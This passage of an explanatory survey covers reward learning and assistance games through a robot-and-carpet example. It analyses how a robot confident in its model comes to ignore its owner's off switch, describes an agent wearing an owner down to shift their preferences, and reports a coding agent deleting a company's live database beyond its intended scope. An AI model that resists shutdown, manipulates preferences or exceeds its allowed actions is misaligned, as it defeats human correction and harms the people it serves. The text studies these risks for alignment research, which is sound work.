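Changing the environment can also help, as washing the wheels did. An agent that observes someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can determine their rewards up to a constant, provided its other assumptions are correct. Some predictions don't require knowing the true reward function. If the direct route became one step longer, the direct route's return would fall from 6 to 5 under both explanations of the detour, so the robot could predict the owner's response without knowing which explanation was right.

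### People who are still learning

Most reward learning assumes that a person's policy is fixed, but people may be mistaken at first about what they like and learn from experience. Someone with a new robot or film subscription, for example, may spend the first few weeks discovering their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an agent can infer during this period if it sees the person's actions but not the rewards they experience.

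They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner eventually stops losing reward, in the sense that the total reward lost over $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_t) \right],$$

grows more slowly than $T$. Here $R^*$ is the true reward function and $a^*$ is the best action. The other kind is Boltzmann-rational, but acts on an estimate of the reward function that gradually approaches the true one. This learner keeps making mistakes even after learning everything.

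| What the agent tries to infer | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A best action | Possible | Conjectured to be possible |
| How often a Boltzmann-rational person would take each action | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured to be possible |
| The value of every action | Impossible to guarantee | Possible |

For the no-regret learner, the agent can find a best action by assuming that the person's last action is the one they like most. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the person loses at most $f(T)$ in total, an agent that always copies the person's previous action loses at most $1 + f(T)$. With several states, it copies the person's last action in the current state.

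The agent can't learn much else from a person's behaviour. A person who always takes the same action may love it and dislike all the others, or may be indifferent between all the actions. They have no regret and behave the same way in either case.

The Boltzmann-rational learner counts how often the person takes each action and infers the rewards from the logarithms of these frequencies. Suppose the owner takes the direct route on their first 20 trips, then discovers that mud stains the carpet and takes the detour 95% of the time. After 100 trips, the owner has driven the detour 76 times and the direct route 24 times. With $\beta = 0.5$, the difference in return is $2 \ln(76/24) \approx 2.3$, which implies a mud penalty of 6.3. After 1,000 trips, the estimate is 9.2. The early crossings still count, but they matter less and less, so the estimate approaches the true value of about 10.

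Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks to zero in this way under suitable conditions. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the agent's grows only slightly faster. The guarantee holds only after the person has tried every action, and it is weak if they rarely take some actions. It also requires the agent to know $\beta$.

The most demanding condition is that the person's estimates approach the truth. An owner who wrongly thinks the carpet is slow will rarely cross it, so they may never discover their mistake. The paper's guarantees don't cover an owner who stops learning too soon. The paper also acknowledges that the Boltzmann-rational model is a questionable description of limited human reasoning, since a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly to make mistakes in exactly the right proportions.

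### When there is no single goal to recover

All of these results assume that somebody has a fixed goal, but training data for language models usually combine the judgements of many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what happens to disagreements among those people. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the reward model, such as who is answering or which standard they are applying.

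Three flatmates share the robot. Two of them don't mind mud and prefer the direct route by 4 points. The third owns the carpet, an heirloom, and thinks a muddy crossing is as bad as losing 100 points. If all three compare the two routes equally often, with $\beta = 0.5$, they choose the direct route in about 59% of their answers. Fitting a reward model as if one person gave all the answers produces a mud penalty of 3.3 points, which is wrong for all three. The robot will then cross the carpet, leaving two people 4 points better off each and the third 96 points worse off.

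Siththaranjan and his colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, if people compare every pair equally often and the reward model is flexible enough. An option's score is the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options. The ranking therefore depends on which other options people see. Suppose the flatmates also compare a longer detour and leaving the robot where it is. All three prefer the ordinary detour to both of these, and the owner of the carpet prefers either one to a muddy crossing.

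| Options that the flatmates compare | Score of the direct route | Score of the detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two routes | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The two routes, a longer detour, and staying put | 0.67 | 0.78 |

(These scores ignore random mistakes.) The detour now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about anything.

Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are judging by different standards, and a cautious agent can avoid options that some of them consider very bad. They tested this on a language model's training data in which some judgements were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. Caution made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them. But the range doesn't determine whose view should count, and a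 robot that always avoided the worst case for anyone would let any one flatmate block an option.

A person can also disagree with their earlier self. Someone who starts watching thrillers may have discovered that they always liked them, or may have acquired a new taste. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that such changes are discoveries, since their learner has one true reward function that never changes. But a new taste would explain what the person watches equally well, and the recommendations they received may have caused it.

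An agent that can influence what people want may have a reason to do so. A robot that muddied the carpet every day might wear its owner down until they stopped caring. If the robot evaluates each trip by what its owner wants at the time, its return would rise from 12 to 16 a trip once the owner gave up. If it always evaluates trips by what the owner wanted at the start, it has no such incentive, but it will keep taking the detour for an owner who has sincerely changed their mind. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and three colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change. Each either allowed some undesirable influence or made the agent too cautious.

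Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent is manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standards of their own reward function. This test would distinguish wearing a person down from giving them a good argument. But to apply it, the agent would have to know which of the person's actions are mistakes, and it can't learn that from their behaviour alone.

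## Teaching and asking as a two-way exchange

People often know that an agent is learning from them and want it to learn the right thing, but inverse reinforcement learning treats them as pursuing their own goals while the agent watches. An agent that can detect that it is missing information can also ask for it. The owner who takes the detour could tell the robot in one sentence whether they mind mud or think the carpet is slow.

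### The assistance game

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a formal model of this exchange, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write the game as

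$$\langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

- $S$ is the set of states and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, as before.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the transition function, which now depends on both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of goals the person might have, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive if the goal is $\theta$.
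- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability of each starting state and goal. Both players know these probabilities, but only the person knows the actual goal.

In this version, the person acts first at each step, and the robot sees the action before choosing its own. The robot has a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible goal, which it updates by Bayes' rule. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected return:

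$$\max_{\pi^H, \pi^R} \ \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; \theta) \right].$$

The person's best action depends on what the robot already believes. An owner who knows the robot has understood about the carpet can stop demonstrating. The robot's inference, in turn, depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else.

Because the players share the reward, they have no conflict of interest. If the carpet gets muddy, the robot and its owner lose the same 10 points, so both gain when the owner teaches and the robot learns.

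### What a question is worth

Suppose the robot in the carpet room thinks a muddy crossing is equally likely to lose its owner 10 points or none. It can pick a route now or ask first.

| Plan | If the carpet doesn't matter | If the carpet matters | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the direct route | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| Take the detour | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ask, then take the better route | 16 | 12 | 14 minus the cost of asking |

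Without asking, the robot can do no better than 12 points, so the question is worth up to 2 points. If the penalty for interrupting the owner is larger than that, the robot should take the detour without asking.

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the carpet matters. Asking is worth $6p$ when $p$ is below 0.4, because the robot would otherwise take the direct route, and $4(1 - p)$ when $p$ is above 0.4, because it would otherwise take the detour. The value peaks at 2.4 when $p = 0.4$, where the two routes have the same expected return. In the earlier example, watching the owner take one detour raised $p$ to 0.89, at which point asking is worth only about 0.4.

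A question is useful to a robot only if the answer could change what the robot does. Suppose a robot knows that it loses either 10 or 20 points for crossing mud, but not which. It is quite uncertain about its owner's goal, but it gains nothing by asking for the exact figure if it will take the detour either way. The same question becomes useful if the robot might later have to choose between a muddy crossing and a clean route that is 15 steps longer.

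Answers are also worth less if they are unreliable. At even odds, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth 1 point instead of 2. An answer that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the robot would have no reason to prefer the direct route even after hearing "the carpet doesn't matter." But a reliable answer can be used again. If the robot will make ten trips and has no other way to find out, one question is worth up to 20 points, which would justify a fairly annoying interruption.

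### Demonstrating for an audience

When people show somebody how to do a task instead of just doing it, they add actions that the task doesn't require but that convey information, according to earlier research that Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*.

Suppose the owner has just washed the robot's wheels and steers it to the door to show it the way. The carpet is safe today, so the direct route has a return of 16 and the detour 12, whether or not the owner minds mud. An owner who only wanted to reach the door would go straight across. But the robot will make its next ten trips with muddy wheels, and it will lose 6 points on each trip if it crosses the carpet instead of taking the detour. Taking the detour now loses the owner 4 points but might save 60 by teaching the robot to avoid the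 carpet.

This works only if the robot recognises that it is being taught. With clean wheels and $\beta = 0.5$, the Boltzmann formula gives the detour a probability of 0.12 whether or not the carpet matters. So a robot that assumes its owner is just doing the task will treat the detour as a slip and learn nothing from it, while one that assumes its owner is teaching will try to infer what the owner meant by going round a carpet that was in no danger.

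Researchers call a person literal if they just do the task, and pedagogic if they choose actions partly for what those actions will teach the robot. A robot can interpret a person's actions literally, as just doing the task, or pragmatically, as also meant to teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a block-building game in which the person can teach the robot without giving up any points. The game starts with two stacked blocks. The person places a third block, then the robot places a fourth. The person wants either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top, placed in either order. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

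If the person wants the first shape, they have to place their block at the side. If they want the second, either position is equally good, and a literal person picks one at random. A block at the side is therefore twice as likely under the first shape. If the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of $b$, then seeing a block at the side raises this to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}.$$

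When $b$ is below 1/3, the result is below 1/2, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this, because placing their own block on top would already be a mistake, and placing it at the side doesn't change the robot's choice. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help either, because even a perfectly rational literal person would choose at random between two equally good positions.

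A pedagogic person who wants the second shape will place their block on top, since only that shape has a block there. A robot that expects this can infer that a block at the side means the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of their goal after one move, whatever it believed before, unless it had ruled that goal out completely.

The gain can disappear when people are less rational. Suppose $b = 0.25$ and the person expects a somewhat erratic robot, with $\beta = 1$. If the person's own $\beta$ is 5, a block at the side raises the probability of the first shape to about 0.86. If the person's $\beta$ is also 1, the block raises it only to about 0.40, the same as under the literal reading, and the robot still builds the wrong shape.

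### How people use reward and punishment

Whether an agent should expect lessons depends on how people teach. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) examines whether people give rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to collect as many as it can, or as messages, expecting the learner to work out which behaviour the teacher has in mind.

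A learner of the second kind treats feedback as evidence about a target policy $\pi^*$. If $f_i$ is the feedback it received for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $h$ is the whole history of the lesson, then

$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

When a teacher rewards every step in the right direction, a learner that reads rewards as messages learns the route, while one that maximises reward finds a loop in which the rewards outweigh the punishments and stays in it. The robot that paced back and forth to collect its owner's bonus for getting closer to the door did this.

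Ho and colleagues tested this on a 3-by-3 grid. A virtual dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. In the first experiment, participants saw 24 different dogs each make a single move, and responded on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. They also said which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing at all, so the researchers could identify loops of moves that a dog would enjoy by the participant's own standards.

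Of 39 participants, 36 created at least one such loop. In one six-step loop, the dog walks most of the path, turns into the garden and comes back to the start. Each lap earned an average of 1.2 points, because the praise for the four good moves outweighed the scolding for the two bad ones.

A follow-up with 80 people tested whether people see praise as a message but a biscuit as an incentive. Half could use only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and half could use only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 of 40 people created loops, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

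Teachers in these experiments also responded only to single moves, so they couldn't phase out the early rewards as a dog improved. In two further experiments, each participant taught one dog over several simulated days. Participants believed they were teaching the dog, but it improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did. Rewards for intermediate steps shrank but didn't disappear. After two perfect days, the average reward for the six-step circuit was still 0.67. After seven, it was 0.19, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, but the intermediate steps still earned about 0.4 each.

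The last three experiments, with 180 people in each, used dogs or children that learned from the feedback. Two of the six learning algorithms treated the feedback as messages, and four treated it as reward to maximise. A simulated teacher that rewarded only reaching the house, and punished stepping backwards or into the garden, could train all six. Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were much less successful at getting the reward maximisers to finish the task. The dogs walked back and forth collecting praise, which the teachers kept giving. Teachers gave the reward maximisers no less praise for intermediate steps than they gave the other learners. In the first of these experiments, they gave more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting this praise.

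One version of the task replaced the dog with a muddy four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. People taught him the same way, and those teaching a reward-maximising Alex had the same trouble.

The experiments are good evidence that an agent shouldn't add up the rewards people give it, but weaker evidence about what people mean by those rewards. In the first experiment, only 15 of the 39 participants consistently marked actions as right or wrong. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither of the two hypotheses predicted. The loops could also come from people not thinking about total reward, a mistake Booth and colleagues found even among experts. But participants in the last three experiments kept rewarding intermediate steps while watching the learner exploit those rewards,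 which is harder to explain as an oversight in planning.

People seem to interpret punishment as a message too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicated the same disapproval.

Chuang and colleagues studied which learners people find easy to teach. They had 791 participants train virtual dogs on a row of four tiles with a door at one end. The dog started beside the door but had to learn to walk home from every tile, so its teacher first had to drive it away from the door. The researchers proved that a teacher who knew the dog's internal state would need the same number of steps for any learner in the family they tested, about 11 on average in this task. But human teachers did best with dogs that had a high learning rate and a low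 discount factor. Such a dog judges each action mostly by the feedback that immediately follows it. Showing people how each possible response would change the dog's value estimates helped only slightly.

A designer could therefore lower the discount factor when an agent learns from live human feedback. But the agent would then give little weight to later consequences, which matter for some goals. The agent can avoid this problem by treating the feedback as evidence about the teacher's goal and planning for that goal with an ordinary discount factor, if its model of the teacher is accurate.

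### The cost of misreading a teacher

A robot may expect a lesson from someone who is only doing the task, or miss a lesson from someone who is trying to teach. In the block-building game, suppose the robot initially gives the first shape a probability of 0.1 and that this is also how often people want it. If everyone acts without errors, the average points per game are:

| | Robot reads the person literally | Robot reads the person as a teacher |
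| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal person | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.8 | 2 |

The robot does worst when it mistakes a literal person for a teacher. Half of the people who want the second shape place their block at the side without meaning anything by it, and the robot confidently builds the first shape.

In 2019 Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argued that this combination is the worst in general. A robot that reads a literal person literally has the right model of them, so no other reading can do better on average. A pedagogic person could always choose to act literally with such a robot, so their teaching can only help. If the robot then recognises the teaching, the result can only improve again. Milli and Dragan concluded that a robot may still be better off reading people literally even when they are trying to teach, because real teachers depart from any particular model of teaching,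 as did the 16 participants who rewarded any step onto the path.

Which reading a robot should use depends not just on this ranking but also on how many people teach and how much there is to gain. If the first shape has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.1, reading a literal person as a teacher loses only 0.1 points, while reading a teacher literally loses 0.6.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different argument for pragmatic reading. A robot that reads a person's actions as deliberate responds more strongly to them, whether or not the person is teaching, so the person has more control over the outcome. In the block-building game, a person who wants the unlikely shape can get it only from such a robot. However, people who place a block carelessly also get a stronger response than they intended.

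Misunderstandings can do more harm as communication becomes more efficient. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot that chooses repeatedly among options on behalf of a person who is still learning which option is best. The two can achieve the best possible performance if the person uses their actions purely to encode what they have learned. But if the robot decodes those actions by a different rule, their performance can be arbitrarily bad.

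### Solving larger games

Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan for what it might come to believe as well as for what might happen. Even a small game, in which a person has 10 possible goals and 10 actions and the robot has 10 possible responses to each action, has $10^{20}$ pairs of policies to consider.

AssistanceZero, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues published in 2025, extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Its assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft. The person might have any of more than $10^{400}$ structures in mind. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and how much reward each action will bring, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan. It outperformed assistants trained to imitate people. In a study with human participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions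 they needed to finish building.

AssistanceZero performs well but doesn't come with a proof that its play is close to optimal. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, provide such a proof for a simpler game. In each of $T$ rounds, the person sees their current goal $\theta_t$ and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The researchers measure success by assistance regret, which compares the rewards $r_t$ that the pair actually earned with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

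$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta_t) \ - \ \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

With $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 0.63, the paper's algorithms limit the growth of this regret to roughly $T^{3/4}$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the pair earns at least 63% of the best possible total. If the two players agree on a code in advance, the rate improves to roughly $T^{1/2}$. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

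In this solution, the person changes their policy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. If an owner changed signals every day, the robot would never have time to learn any of them.

These guarantees require the person to run a learning algorithm that works out good policies for both players, and then to play the human part. They also assume that the assistant sees the reward after every round, even though assistance games are used because that reward is hard to state. Goals may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does, so the guarantees don't cover a robot that changes its owner's goals by wearing the owner down. Nothing carries over between rounds except what the players have learned, which excludes lasting effects such as a carpet left muddy from the day before.

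Lazarski and Fernández Fisac make a different simplification. Their robot imagines a literal person, then a robot that learns from that person, then a person who anticipates that robot. It interprets its actual owner as this last person. One round of such reasoning is not guaranteed to be enough in general, but they prove that it gives an optimal solution if each goal has its own set of best signals that it shares with no other goal, sending one of these signals never reduces the return that a fully informed team could earn, and both players are perfectly rational in the limit.

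The block-building game meets these conditions, but the example of the owner who demonstrates the detour with clean wheels does not, because the signal carries a 4-point penalty. The method's computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions per player, so it is fast for two shapes but impractical for $10^{400}$ structures unless the robot can narrow them down first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked their results by calculation in the two-shape example. They leave signals that only partly identify the goal to later work.

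### Whether uncertainty keeps an agent correctable

Many researchers find assistance games attractive because an agent that is unsure of the goal has a reason to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell shows that an agent uncertain about the value of outcomes has an incentive to seek supervision.

Suppose a cupboard blocks the detour, so the robot can only cross the carpet or stay where it is, and staying has a return of 0. The carpet may be an heirloom, in which case mud would reduce the return by 30 points. Crossing has a return of 16 if the carpet is ordinary and −14 if it is an heirloom, so at even odds the expected return is 1. If the robot first gives its owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner does so only when the carpet is an heirloom, the expected return is 8. The robot therefore gains 7 points on average by leaving the switch alone.

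But this incentive shrinks as the robot learns. If it estimates only a 1% chance that the carpet is an heirloom, deferring to its owner gains 0.14 points. If it also estimates that the owner presses the wrong button 5% of the time, deferring has an expected return of 15.04 and crossing regardless has 15.70, so by its own estimates the robot now does better if it ignores the switch.

An agent that is uncertain about its goal values a correction for the information it contains. Once the agent has learned everything it can from people, further objections give it no new information, so it has no reason to obey them. Uncertainty about its goal may therefore only delay the point at which the agent stops deferring to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

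One reply is that ignoring the off switch is harmless if the robot has learned the right goal, because an owner who reaches for the switch by mistake would, on reflection, want the robot to carry on. Hadfield-Menell also shows that a robot can improve on a person's decisions only if it sometimes departs from their orders, so a robot that always obeys is less useful than it could be.

The reply assumes that the agent's initial beliefs and its human model are sound. Suppose the designers let the robot consider that the owner may overestimate how long the carpet takes to cross, but not that the owner may mind mud on it. Each time the owner stops the robot at the edge of the carpet, it becomes more confident that they are wrong about the distance. Eventually it crosses despite their protests, believing this is best for them. More corrections won't help, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability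 of a goal that the robot never considered. Hadfield-Menell proves a related result, that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about will, with some positive probability, forever continue to take worse actions than it could.

In 2018 Ryan Carey constructed examples in which an error in the agent's reward model removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that reliable shutdown should require as little as possible to be correct, such as one small component that engineers can check, rather than an entire set of prior beliefs and a model of human behaviour.

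Others would keep the agent's uncertainty but make it harder to lose. Designers can give the agent a much wider range of possible goals, reserve some probability for considerations that nobody has listed, and allow for goals that change, so that there is always something left to learn. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, since the agent still interprets every correction through its model of the human. Uncertainty also isn't sufficient. In the block-building game, the literal-minded robot is still far from certain, yet a person who wants the less likely shape cannot change what it builds.

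The heirloom example gives a rough estimate of the loss from an unconditional off switch. If the robot is right that the carpet is almost certainly ordinary, always obeying the switch loses about 0.66 points a trip because of the owner's mistakes. If the carpet is an heirloom, ignoring the switch loses 13.3 points a trip. Obeying is therefore better if there is more than about a 5% chance that the robot's confidence is misplaced in this way. The designers have to estimate that chance, because the robot's own calculation assumes its model is correct.

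## Giving goals in ordinary language

The owner of the muddy robot could simply say "keep the mud off the carpet". Language also lets people talk about things that aren't there yet, such as a carpet arriving next week, and about dangers that nobody would want to demonstrate.

A sentence can express a command ("go round the carpet"), a goal ("I'd rather wait than have mud on the carpet") or a fact ("the left wheel sticks"). The agent must still work out how widely the sentence applies. "Go round the carpet" might apply to one trip or to every carpet the robot encounters.

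### Instructions and descriptions

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares instructions with descriptions of what is valuable. In its example, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. An instruction names a mushroom to pick, while a description gives the value of one feature. Green adds 2 points and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and plain red mushrooms are worth nothing.

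The guide sees the tourist's first patch of mushrooms but not the later ones. If the tourist will visit $H$ patches in total, the value of a message $u$ is

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where the two terms are the tourist's expected reward in the first patch and in an average later one. The horizon $H$ measures how long the tourist will have to manage alone.

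Suppose each patch contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom, and the first has a spotted red one (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2). A tourist told to pick the spotted red mushroom does so whenever they see one, and otherwise picks at random. A tourist told that green is worth 2 picks a green mushroom if there is one, and otherwise also picks at random. Their average rewards per patch are:

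| Patches visited | "Pick the spotted red one" | "Green is worth 2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 1.09 |

The description is useless in the first patch, which has nothing green in it, but it helps in most of the others. In general, instructions work better when someone supervises the agent closely, and descriptions work better when it has to act on its own. An owner watching a single trip can simply say "go round the carpet", but before a month away they would do better to explain how much they mind mud.

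Sumers and colleagues tested whether people adapt in this way by asking participants to advise 28 tourists each, using messages chosen from drop-down menus. After screening, they had 2,772 messages from 99 people. Participants favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when it was two or four, and 96 of the 99 used both.

The agent can learn more if it considers why the speaker chose a particular message. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, so the agent shouldn't generalise far from it, while a description suggests that the speaker is thinking ahead. An agent that inferred both the values and the speaker's horizon (how far ahead the speaker was thinking) earned an average of 0.94 in later patches, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages literally. Agents that assumed a fixed horizon did worse than the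 one that inferred it. Even an agent that knew the true horizon did slightly worse, at 0.93, because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

A speaker who cared only about the tourist's rewards would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots were worth 2 to make sure the tourist noticed them. Participants regularly chose the true statement even when an exaggeration would have earned the tourist more. An agent can therefore treat a description as evidence of the actual value.

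The experiment made communication unusually easy. The researchers taught participants the values, the agent understood every word, and nobody had to plan more than one action ahead. Instructions also have the advantage of being able to express goals that depend on the past, which the mushroom task can't show. For example, no reward function over the painting robot's states can express the simple instruction "Paint the two rooms different colours".

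### What people say when they teach

People who can write whatever they like also react to what the agent has just done. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) put 208 people into pairs. In each of ten rounds, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen collecting coloured shapes. The teacher, who could see what the shapes were worth, then sent chat messages.

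A program classified the feedback as evaluative, such as "not a good move", in 63% of rounds and descriptive, such as "I think Yellow is bad", in 34%. Only 6% of rounds contained imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better". The figures add up to more than 100% because some teachers used several forms in one round. Teachers usually started with descriptions and switched to praise as the learner improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, the teachers went back to descriptions. Imperative feedback was probably rare because naming the best set of objects to collect takes more words than describing which objects are good.

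To learn from these messages, an agent needs to know what each one is about. Sumers and colleagues treat the sentiment of a message, $\zeta$, as a noisy measurement of the teacher's values:

$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}.$$

Here $w$ lists the value of each feature and $f$ marks which features the message is about. Praise is about everything the robot just did, a command is about the action it names, and a description is about only the features it mentions.

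If the owner in the carpet room says "good job" after a clean detour, $f$ contains eight steps, one arrival and no mud. The literal version of this learner therefore learns nothing about mud, even if the owner gave the praise because there was none. "I don't like mud on the carpet" lets it update the weight on mud directly. A second version, which made extra assumptions about what teachers mean, performed nearly as well as human learners when people taught it. The human learners also had the advantage of seeing their scores.

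### Language models that write reward functions

A regression like this requires someone to list the features in advance. A large language model can instead turn a sentence into code for a reward function. In *Eureka* (2023), Yecheng Jason Ma, William Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short description of a task and the source code of a simulated environment. GPT-4 wrote several candidate reward functions, and a standard algorithm trained an agent on each. GPT-4 then received statistics from the best run and wrote improved versions. Across 29 environments, the final reward functions beat ones written by human experts on 83% of the tasks.

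*Eureka* picked the best candidate using a separate measure of success that people had already written. The goal therefore came partly from that measure, and the language model mainly supplied knowledge of how to reach it. *Eureka* also automates the trial and error that led many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study to overfit. In another version, people watched the agent and described what they wanted changed, which is closer to communicating a goal in words.

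A sentence usually makes clear whether a reward should be positive or negative, but not how large it should be. Suppose a robot's owner says "get to the door quickly, but try not to muddy the carpet". A language model might reasonably set the penalty for mud at 3 points or 10, but the robot will cross the carpet if the penalty is 3 and take the detour if it is 10. The model has to set the number using general information about people. If the measure of success counts only arrivals and time, repeated training runs will favour the smaller penalty.

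Designers who can write down what counts as success can avoid some of this risk by asking the model for a potential function instead of a reward function.

### Written documents that guide training

Developers of general-purpose language models can't write a separate reward function for everything users might request. Some instead write a document about how the model should behave and use it to produce training signals. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. The model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and those judgements replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

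OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024. The document ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers who build products on the model, and developers' instructions above users'. Instructions in other text the model reads, such as a web page, have no authority by default. People who write and rate training examples can use the Model Spec as a guide. OpenAI has also trained models directly on written safety policies, so that they recall the relevant passage and reason about it before they answer.

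The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies more on judgement and less on rules. Anthropic's models use it to generate training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. The constitution distinguishes a person's immediate request from their deeper goal and from the standards they expect but don't mention. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. They probably also want to keep the same programming language, which is an unstated standard like the owner's concern for the carpet. Under the constitution, the model should look for such standards.

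Neither document can settle every case. Jifan Zhang, Henry Sleight and colleagues tested this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), using requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values, such as fairness and commercial success. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models broke the Model Spec much more often on the requests where they disagreed most. Language models judging compliance often interpreted the same passage differently, so some of these failures come from the document's wording.

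*SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, measured how well models follow more ordinary statements in such documents. It used developers' own models as judges and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Satisfying a judge from the same developer is a weak standard, since both models may misread a passage in the same way, but a developer's models should at least meet it.

### Instructions that leave out the target

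A deployed agent also has to interpret its instructions. In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on a test copy of the systems of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car-rental businesses, when it deleted the company's live database and backups. The user had meant the agent to stay within the test copy, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderspecBench, a benchmark to measure this kind of mistake in DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its 69 task families include deleting old code branches, restarting services and silencing alerts. Each family is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour.

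Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same while the instruction varies in three ways:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague request.
- Target certainty also has four levels, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels, depending on whether the instruction places the action in a contained setting or a shared one where mistakes spread and can't be undone.

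This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 instructions in all. The agents worked without asking permission for each command. A program compared the system's state before and after each run, so the main scores didn't depend on grading by a language model.

The researchers tested three models in five combinations of model and harness. A harness is the program that carries out a model's commands and returns the results to it. The table gives percentages of all runs.

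| Model and harness | Correct action only | Wrong target | Too broad | Either mistake | Asked the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
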